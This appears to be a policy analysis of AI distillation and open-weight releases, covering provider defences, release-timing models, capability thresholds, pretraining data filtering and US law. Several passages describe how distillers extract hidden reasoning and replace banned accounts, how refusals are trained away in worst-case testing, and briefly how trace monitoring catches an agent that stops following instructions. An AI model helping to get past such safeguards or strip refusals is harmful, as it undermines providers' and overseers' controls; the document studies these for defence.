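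Some researchers shorten traces on purpose before distillation. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) took about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models compress them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. Training on the compressed traces was 2 to 7.6 times as fast, and the students' own outputs were 3 to 19 times shorter. The length of a trace is therefore a burden for the distiller as well as a source of information. A provider's summary is less helpful than these compressed traces, because the provider can leave out the steps a student needs.

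Final answers are harder to protect. A programming customer pays for working code, and a customer using an agent needs to see the commands it ran and the files it changed. A distiller can train on these outputs, and can still use the hosted model to write tasks and grade the student model's work.

OpenAI tries to prevent these uses by contract. Its revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, forbid customers who are building a competing model from using OpenAI's models to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. The ban also applies to anyone who does this for another company. It gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but is unlikely to deter a lab that already uses false identities.

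### Altering outputs so that students learn less

A provider could instead let customers see the reasoning but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how the teacher picks each token. Where ordinary sampling at temperature T gives a token with score zᵢ a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), the altered version uses

exp(zᵢ/T + λΔᵢ),

where Δᵢ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets how strongly the estimate counts. The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it calculates Δᵢ with a stand-in model of its own.

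If an out-of-place token has a probability of 0.1%, and λΔᵢ is 3 for that token and 0 for all others, its probability rises to about 2%. Most of the text stays sensible, but strange fragments appear now and then. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives the example of computer code turning up in a problem about school students' money.

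With the teacher's accuracy held at 80%, the students' accuracy fell from 62% with ordinary sampling to about 45% with altered sampling. The comparison doesn't include any accuracy the teacher lost in falling to 80%, and customers who read the trace have to put up with the odd fragments. The speaker expected that filtering could defeat the method. Other researchers have tried instructing the teacher to write less useful traces, or altering only the few steps that the rest of the reasoning depends on, so that the text stays coherent.

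It would be a strange choice to alter final answers in this way, because customers need them to be correct.

Providers could more easily use the method on text that customers seldom read closely. For hosted models that already hide their full traces, this is mainly the summaries, and a 17-point loss might not persist after the reinforcement learning that Javaheri and colleagues describe.

### Marks that reveal a student's teacher

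A watermark in the teacher's output may later help to identify which teacher a student was trained on, though it doesn't make the student less capable. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice, because the halves keep changing. A student trained on enough of this text may learn a slight preference for the same choices.

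A tester with plenty of text can detect even a small preference. A student that was never trained on marked text should choose from the favoured half 50% of the time. If a student does so 51% of the time over 62,500 tokens, the difference is five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. When the student's weights are public, the provider can generate that much text on its own machines.

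Such a result would not show how the marked text reached the student. People post AI-written text online, and a lab can pick it up by accident or buy it from someone else. Marks are also weaker in code, where the teacher often has only one sensible choice for the next token. They are more useful for supporting an accusation than for delaying a lab, because the test can be run only after the student has been trained.

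### Detecting campaigns and banning accounts

A single request for training data often looks like ordinary work, so providers look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic lists the signs as a huge volume of requests in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and content especially valuable for training. Providers also look for accounts that share payment methods or send requests in step with one another. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences working on batches of requests could be more effective than the defences they broke.

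OpenAI links the accounts in a distillation campaign and closes them together. It now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, far more than before the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Bans limit how much each account can collect, but not necessarily how much the whole campaign collects. In February, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost.

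Checking customers before they get access should make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had used most often to set up false accounts. It also doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI now requires companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models, but not before building a model into a feature of their own app.

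IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that these measures won't change the labs' incentives much. The labs presumably knew they were breaking the terms of use and carried on because they lost little compared with what they gained. Resellers also earn more when distillers send more traffic. This is a good argument against relying on bans alone, but it predates the measures of autumn 2026, and two Chinese labs have since reportedly blamed stronger safeguards for slowing their work.

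Stricter checks also affect people whom providers may want to keep as customers. Ai2 built its open research models partly on closed models' outputs, and according to CNAS, OpenAI offers tools for authorised distillation. Distillation against a provider's wishes also happens outside China. Interconnects reports that Elon Musk's xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and that Musk, when asked about it in court, said that AI companies generally distil. Providers therefore have to judge who is sending requests and why, which the requests alone may not reveal.

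### Why distillers can move to another provider

If one provider protects its model, a distiller can go to a rival with a similar model and weaker defences. Anthropic makes this point and urges other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar protections. Moonshot has reportedly already turned to Google's and Meta's models. Google reported distillation campaigns against its own models in February, and its defences now affect how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts work, as well as its own.

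How much a distiller loses by switching teachers depends on how good the next-best one is. If that model is a month behind, protecting the best model from distillation gains roughly a month at most. Open-weight models limit this loss for most actors, but they are less useful to Moonshot, which already makes the strongest open-weight model.

IAPS says smaller providers and companies that offer many models through one service often lack the expertise to defend themselves, which leaves another gap. OpenAI and Anthropic share signs of distillation with other companies, and governments could support that exchange. OpenAI recommends that developers check answers and tool requests for leaked reasoning, keep a record of successful attacks, and rerun them whenever they update their defences. It also wants partners to agree on common standards for closing accounts, so that a customer banned by one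 company doesn't get the same model from another.

### What the defences cost honest customers and providers

Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At the $85 per 100 million tokens that UK AISI paid for runs of Opus 4.6, a trillion tokens would bring in $850,000. At thirty times that rate, they would bring in about $25 million. The higher figure is closer if much of the text was newly written. A company of Anthropic's size can afford to lose either amount, but distillers are paying customers and defences cost money, so a provider that only considered this year's income would do little to stop them.

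Wrongly blocked requests disrupt legitimate customers' work. Even an error rate under 0.1% can matter, because an agent can make a thousand requests during one job. If errors were independent and occurred at exactly 0.1%, that agent would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Real errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most customers would see none and a few would see many.

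The share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how common extraction attempts are. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of other requests. If one request in a hundred is an attempt, about 10% of blocked requests are legitimate. If one in ten thousand is, about 92% are. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so honest customers bear a larger share of those charges when attempts are rare. Anthropic measured its error rate itself, and OpenAI's November document doesn't give one.

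Developers who edit conversations for good reasons have to change their software. Many shorten an agent's history to save money, or replace a long result with a summary. Under the new rules, such edits can make the model lose its earlier reasoning and have to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and may produce a worse answer. Both companies offer tools that shorten a conversation without this effect, and these problems should ease as developers adopt the tools.

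The loss of visible reasoning could last longer. O’Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to check what an agent is doing. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and noticing that early can prevent a destructive action.

This objection is right about the value of traces, but the autumn measures took away less than it implies. OpenAI's customers already saw only summaries, which they can still read, and they can still record every command an agent runs. They can't compare a summary with the original trace when something looks wrong. A provider could reduce this problem by giving full traces to customers it has vetted, though that would create new places for traces to leak. It could also run its own checks on the hidden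 reasoning and report warnings, but customers would have to trust those checks.

### Vetted users, company products and internal use

Limiting a model to vetted users shuts out most distillers at once. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got a comparable model. Two months can matter when capabilities improve quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Anthropic still applies its checks on thinking blocks to every API account using Mythos 5.2, which makes sense because a vetted customer's account could be stolen or misused.

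Vetting works better for a few hundred organisations than for millions of customers. It also lets the provider decide which defenders get help. A large software company can apply for access more easily than the volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program, who may most need help finding its flaws.

A company can reach more people by offering a model only inside its own products than by vetting customers. In Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps, the company's software manages the thinking blocks, so customers don't have to. Without an API, the provider also has more control over the model's input and can notice unusually heavy use more easily. But people can still copy the answers, and other companies can't build the model into their own services. If anyone can sign up, this measure is weaker against distillation than vetting, though it restricts ordinary users much less.

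Distillers work through models on offer, as Toner explained to the Senate, so a developer can prevent them from distilling a model directly by not serving it. The developer can still use the model for research or to train smaller public models, though a rival can distil some of the internal model's abilities from those public models. Keeping a model internal also prevents outside defenders from using it, and does not protect against theft of the weights or independent discovery by another lab.

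### How much delay each measure adds

The table gives a rough comparison using the inputs of the earlier worked example, including a tenfold compute gap, a fourfold saving from distillation and a three-month minimum for collecting outputs and training on them. It assumes no open release and no other suitable teacher. Nobody has measured how much hiding traces reduces the fourfold saving, so the reduction used here is an assumption.

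| Provider's measure | Actor gets the capability | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 months | 0 |
| Hidden traces cut the saving to threefold | 8.1 months | 1.9 months |
| Hidden traces cut the saving to twofold | 10.8 months | 4.6 months |
| Vetted access only for 2 months | 6.1 months | 0 |
| Vetted access only for 6 months | 9.0 months | 2.9 months |
| No outside access at all | 15.4 months | 9.3 months |

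Two months of vetted access add no delay here because the actor would be waiting for chips anyway. It could start collecting outputs in month 2, finish by month 5, and still not have enough compute until month 6.1. After about three months, each further month of restriction adds a month of delay, until the actor would do better to train without a teacher. For an actor with plenty of chips, the restriction would cause delay from the first day. Short periods of vetted access are therefore most useful against distillers with plenty of chips, while hiding traces can slow a lab short of chips even if the model is public.

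Zhipu's delay, which a source partly blamed on safeguards, is consistent with the smaller effect of hidden traces. Moonshot matched Mythos 5, apparently without distilling it, but could still learn from public models, including the Fable line. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that vetted access adds little, because it doesn't show what would have happened if every comparable model had been restricted.

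Other routes can cancel any of these gains. If a rival offers an equally good, unprotected teacher in month 3, the actor again gets the capability after 6.1 months, whatever the first provider does. If a developer that doesn't depend on distillation publishes comparable weights in month 5, the actor downloads them, and none of the measures in the table delays it. If the developer publishing the weights does depend on distillation, measures that slow distillation also postpone the release.

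## Choices about whether, when and how to release weights

None of these defences protects a model whose weights are public, so a developer that wants to slow the spread of a capability also has to decide what to do with the weights. It can keep them closed, publish them after a set time or once defenders are ready, publish only weaker models, or publish a model that never learned a particular skill.

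Developers that release weights have mostly done so on the day they announced the model or soon after. OpenAI was slower with GPT-2, releasing the largest version 264 days after announcing it, by Commey's account. Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss came with their weights on the day of the announcement, and Kimi K3's weights followed after 11 days.

### Keeping weights closed or waiting a fixed time

The table extends the earlier worked example to a leading developer's choice about its own weights. A rival lab under chip controls needs 15.4 months to match the model by training its own, or 6.1 months if it can distil the model through hosted access. A criminal group can get the capability only by downloading published weights. The table shows how many months pass before each actor has the capability, with and without another developer publishing a comparable model in month 5.

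| Leading developer's choice | Rival lab, no other release | Rival lab, other release | Criminals, no other release | Criminals, other release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish after 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Publish after 12 months, host meanwhile | 6.1 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Never publish, host | 6.1 | 5 | never | 5 |
| Never publish, no outside access | 15.4 | 5 | never | 5 |

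Waiting a fixed time before releasing weights delays others by at most that time. A three-month wait delays both the rival lab and criminals by the full three months here, because neither has a quicker route. A twelve-month wait delays the rival lab by only six months, but it delays criminals by the full year unless somebody else publishes first. Waiting a long time or never releasing the weights therefore mainly delays people who can't train or distil a comparable model themselves, and only until another developer releases one. The table leaves out theft of the weights and misuse of the hosted model, both of which would shorten some of these delays.

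A fixed waiting period before release is easy to announce and easy for outsiders to check. But it is the same length for a minor update as for a large jump in capability, and it ends whether or not anyone has used the time.

A developer's preference is a poor guide to which choice is best for everyone else. Commey points out that a lab earns money from hosted access whether or not closed weights make anyone safer. A lab that publishes its weights can gain users and set technical standards while other people suffer the harms of misuse.

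### Waiting until defenders have prepared

Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model before the public gets the weights. They still have to find flaws, test repairs and install them before anyone is safer. Commey's condition for a real head start is that they finish before the adversary gets a comparable model by its own means and before the public release:

T_P < min(T_S, τ),

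where T_P is the time the defenders need, T_S is the time the adversary needs, and τ is the length of the window. If both times are random with constant rates, μ for the defenders and λ for the adversary, the chance of meeting the condition is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders beat the adversary if there is no deadline. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

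In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year, so they take 4.8 months on average, and the adversary's rate is 0.95 a year. The fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and with a one-year window the bracket is 1 − e^(−3.45), or 0.968. Multiplying the two shows that defenders get their head start 70% of the time. The adversary is first 27% of the time, and in the remaining 3% the release comes before either has finished.

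Extending the window indefinitely would raise the chance of success only from 70% to 72%. The speeds of the defenders and the adversary matter much more. If the defenders took two years on average and the adversary three months, the chance of success with the same one-year window would be 11%. Chip controls can help by slowing the adversary. Halving the adversary's rate raises the baseline chance from 70% to 80%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 84%.

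The formula describes one representative deployment, so it can't show how much of the world's software the selected defenders cover. It also leaves out repairs that don't work and recipients who leak the model.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to this policy among recent open-weight releases. According to KIberblick, the company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that trusted partners got access first and that Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, after what the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) describes as two additional weeks of safety evaluation.

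*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an example of staged release. Zhipu wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, so the company is partly judging its own conduct. According to the framework, Zhipu published once its own evaluations and release preparations were complete, a condition that did not depend on whether defenders were ready. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders have a 9% chance of finishing first with a 14-day window. Security companies had used the model to find flaws in 269 software projects, and two weeks is very little time for that many maintainers to fix them and get the fixes to users.

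Commey would tie the release to milestones instead, such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not otherwise install repairs. Some defenders will never be ready, so a developer has to choose a milestone that is demanding enough to matter but not so demanding that the weights are never released.

Commey also compares this policy with three others, counting benefits, misuse and the harm from being unable to recall a model. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly better than immediate release with default safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled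 access was best in 32% of cases. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a developer should measure than for choosing a policy.

### Publishing only below a capability threshold

A developer can also base release decisions on what a model can do. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights, models for research and development would be open or restricted depending on their abilities, and only vetted organisations would get access to models at or near the frontier. They want regulators or an independent body to assign models to tiers.

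Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer would publish a green-zone model in full, restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer has to account for what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by training it further. The threshold can rise as society becomes better at withstanding misuse.

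Whether a release threshold delays a fixed capability depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative to the frontier. An absolute limit, such as a bar on releasing models that can build working exploits without help, keeps that capability out of the developer's open releases however far the frontier has moved. A relative limit rises as the frontier advances, so it can eventually allow the same capability to be released. Tse and colleagues combine absolute red lines with a rule that models well below the closed frontier need only light evaluation. That rule suits a government concerned with its lead but is too lenient for one trying to delay a fixed capability, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox illustrate.

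A threshold is also only as reliable as the test used to apply it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that releases weights because a model tested below a threshold is relying on the test to show that the model is safe.

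### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most thorough attempt at such a test in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers usually measured how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what it could do after others modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained the larger version further to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The team assumed an actor with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

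In biology, OpenAI compared the specially trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's four tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but its lead was clear on only one test. On four other tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access.

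In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, which did better throughout. Extra training hardly helped, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to reach a 75% success rate. A well-resourced actor might be able to make that many attempts offline, but on a live system they would probably expose the intruder.

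OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, and released it. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave none of the other models the same extra training. But OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-prepared actor might have got more out of gpt-oss. The cyber result also reflects model capabilities at the time, and the same procedure would surely produce a different result for an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5.

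Few developers have followed the example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessment of this kind, and Tse and colleagues want developers to treat it as a necessary step.

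For GLM-5.3, Zhipu announced systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and OpenAI's procedure was designed to discount those. The licence adds little protection. According to IT之家, it requires a security review only of organisations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell access to the model.

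### Leaving a dangerous capability out

A downloader cannot uncover a skill that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by removing certain biology texts from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full data for one and filtered versions for the others.

The filter worked in two stages. A program searched documents for terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 biology documents, and let more than 90% of them through without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the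 final one.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The gap in their knowledge persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, over ten times as much training as the protections that developers add after the main training had withstood.

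Whether that is enough depends on the actor. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of what the original training used, so an actor with a tenth of the developer's compute could immediately train on many times that number, and chip controls would hardly delay it. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get, because producing it takes money and experts. Leaving a capability out should therefore delay criminals without such experts for longer than it delays a state. Even that delay could end suddenly, because one capable team can publish an altered model for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues point out about safeguards in general.

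The study has other limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through a search tool. The models were small and not especially capable, and multiple-choice questions about biology are only a rough measure of the ability to do harm. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text.

OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. It roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible if half the data on a subject is still enough for a model to learn it, though Casper and colleagues say developers disclose too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

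Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity than to biology, because a developer can sell a coding assistant that knows little virology but would struggle to sell one that doesn't understand software bugs. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities that are closely bound up with useful ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive security.

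Newer work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in their models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones. The protein study trains models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering and measures how much compute it takes to restore the missing capability. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering as a safeguard. The training data of Evo 2, for instance, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Before this study, nobody had tested how durable the safeguard is in such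 models.

Other researchers try to confine a capability to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before publishing. A single training run would then produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that this method has worked only at small scale. Another approach would encrypt a model so that it runs only with the developer's authorisation, which they describe as promising but unproven on frontier models.

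### Whether only the added risk counts

OpenAI's comparison with existing open-weight models uses the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds given what people can already do. If anyone can already download a model that is just as good at attacking software, withholding another one doesn't delay anyone, but it does keep defenders, researchers and businesses from using it. Judging a model only by its abilities would count harms that would have happened without its release.

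This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but repeating it can allow a large total increase in capability, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept any model that scores no more than ten percentage points above the best existing open-weight model on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so Kimi K3, at 32%, passes, and the limit rises to 42%. GLM-5.3, at 54%, fails, but two intermediate releases would have raised the limit enough for it to pass. The score would then have more than doubled, with every release within the ten-point limit.

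Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Zhang notes that on one of their biology tests, the best models were already within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. At that level, it is not very reassuring that a model is no riskier than the others.

Zhang points out that such comparisons also need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer can make its model look harmless by comparing it with closed models, although many attackers can't use those models' full abilities. Fixing the reference date would stop the baseline from rising gradually. If developers had to compare every release with GLM-5.2, the limit in the example would stay at 34%. They would eventually have to move the date, since comparing a model with ones that everybody has long had serves no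 purpose, but they would then have to defend the whole increase at once.

For consistency, the same test should apply to benefits. If a comparable model is already available, another release adds little risk, but it usually adds little benefit for defenders too. The exception is a release that is cheaper, easier to run or better suited to people who could not use the earlier one.

### What open weights are good for

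Some of the benefits of open weights can't come from a hosted service. Defenders can run an open-weight model on material they may not send to another company. Commey notes, for example, that Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 itself after the July 2026 break-in, which kept its records of over 17,000 attacker actions in-house. Hospitals and government offices need the same privacy in their ordinary work. A local model also runs without an internet connection.

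Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally. According to Casper and colleagues, R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and let smaller companies build products without depending on a competitor's prices and rules.

Access to open weights matters most outside the few countries with large data centres. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of those had regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without them can still download a smaller model and adapt it to its own language and laws. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District,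 argues that if richer countries restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised providers.

That argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from chip smuggling and from employees who use forbidden AI tools at work, not from a case in which developers withheld an open-weight model. Most of these benefits also don't depend on the most dangerous capabilities. A school, clinic or small software company loses little if the best available open-weight model can't build exploits, and most researchers lose little from a delay of a few months.

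Defenders need tools about as good as the attackers'. Commey suggests giving vetted incident responders a strong, unpublished model to run inside their own security boundary. This would have met Hugging Face's need. Volunteer maintainers without vetted access might still need a public release.

### Why one country's restraint preserves little delay

The open-weight lag is a fair measure of how long American developers delay anyone who can download open weights by keeping their own weights closed. If all Chinese releases stopped, the lag would grow by only about three months on one index, because Amazon's Ergo would still be available. Whether American developers keep their weights closed or Chinese developers stop releasing theirs, the delay lasts only until the next-best developer releases its weights.

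Suppose five labs in different countries could each independently publish a comparable model after an average of 15 months. Adding their rates, as Commey does, gives an average wait of 3 months for the first release. If one lab refrains, the wait grows to 3.75 months, about three weeks longer. If three refrain, it is 7.5 months, and if four do, it is 15. The fourth lab to hold back adds ten times as much delay as the first, so a lab or country that acts alone accepts all the disadvantages of restraint for a small part of its possible benefit.

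A state that already has a comparable model gains nothing from another release. Commey argues that restricting release in that case takes tools away from defenders without weakening the state, and that only the misuse it prevents by less capable actors can justify it.

This is therefore a coordination problem, and there are a few signs of interest in coordinating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open weights an area of mutual interest, since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. According to ChinaTechNews, a researcher at Concordia AI said that GLM-5.3 was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release on safety grounds.

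Zhipu's two-week wait before publishing GLM-5.3 did delay public access to that level of skill at building exploits, because no other open-weight model matched it that August. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that model probably builds exploits at least as well as GLM-5.3, judging by its results on UK AISI's networks. If it does, the delay would have been about ten weeks longer if Zhipu had never published.

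## Government rules on weights, model access and distillation

A developer that keeps its weights private adds little delay if others keep publishing theirs. A government can require every developer under its authority to keep weights private, but most of the leading open-weight labs are in China, outside American jurisdiction. The United States has adopted or considered rules on sending weights abroad, access to hosted models, distillation, and the domestic use of Chinese models. Few of these rules would stop someone from downloading weights that a Chinese lab has already published.

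### Export controls on weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control exports of model weights. It would have required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models. US export law generally doesn't cover published information, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

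The control applied to model weights. A company that wanted to install its closed model in a foreign data centre would often have needed the government's permission, which gave the government a chance to require good security there. Customers who use a model through an API never receive the weights, so the rule did not restrict distillation.

Even without the exemption, the threshold was too high to cover today's open-weight models. Kimi K3 probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a third of the threshold at most. As methods improve, a given capability also takes fewer operations to reach, so a fixed threshold eventually stops covering it. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 will take 10²⁵ by early 2027. If it falls tenfold each year, the same capability took only 10²⁵ by January 2026.

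Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would rescind the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricts renting chips abroad. The repeal left the United States without a general export control on weights.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can control a single product without a general rule by notifying a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that particular exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect without public consultation. In April 2025 the department used this power to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

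Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). It required licences for the Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Anthropic suspended two models until 1 July. Mills describes this as the first direct use of export controls on model weights, which is fair, since the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The letter came in the same month as an executive order that set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

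The letter's legal scope is uncertain. CNAS reported in June that BIS did not count cloud services or answers sent through an API as controlled items. On that reading, a licence requirement for weights would not by itself stop Anthropic from answering requests from abroad. The suspension still cut off access more completely than any of the proposed distillation laws would.

It probably caused little delay to rival labs, because it lasted a month at most and other good teacher models stayed available, including Anthropic's Opus line and other companies' models. A lab short of chips might have spent that month waiting for compute anyway. However, the loss was immediate for ordinary customers and defenders.

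The suspension makes the strongest form of the White House's claim that Moonshot used Fable to build Kimi K3 harder to believe. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported the accusation on 22 July. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable had been available for only part of June and about two weeks of July.

Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, so the directive did not keep them off the market for long. It still showed that the government can interrupt access to a hosted model within weeks, but no comparable order could withdraw K3.

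### Which laws distillation breaks

A distiller usually pays for a model's answers and trains another model on them, and it isn't obvious which law this breaks. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that it is not theft of the model. Copyright doesn't help the developer much, because an AI system can't be an author and an answer is protected only if a person contributed enough to it. Distillation also doesn't copy the developer's code or, by itself, use a patented method.

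Trade secret law is a closer fit. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers, so Sokhansanj thinks a claim based on them would very probably fail. Sokhansanj accepts that this objection would not apply to a model's full hidden reasoning, but found no evidence in July that distillers were obtaining it.

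That part of the argument is now out of date. OpenAI has since reported that distillers extracted protected reasoning, and Anthropic's encryption of its models' reasoning looks like a reasonable step to keep it secret. A trade secret claim over extracted reasoning seems stronger than it did in the summer, although a court would still have to accept it. A claim over final answers is still weak.

The other law that might apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they were allowed to see. A distiller who opens an honest account and violates the terms of use is therefore probably not committing a crime under the act, though one who returns under a false name after a ban might be. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be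 wire fraud.

However, American courts have trouble reaching the people involved. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Even if a lawsuit shuts down one reseller, a lab in Beijing can find another. Most proposals therefore rely on trade restrictions and sanctions.

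### NSTM-4 and the bills in Congress

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* treats the memorandum and a bill that a House committee approved the day before as the start of a government response.

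NSTM-4 commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them develop good defences, and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable. It also acknowledges that distillation has legitimate uses, including in making open-weight models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) criticises it for not specifying penalties and not addressing chips, including those that distillers rent abroad. The BIS rule of November 2026 now partly covers chips rented abroad, though it applies to large Chinese customers whether or not they distil.

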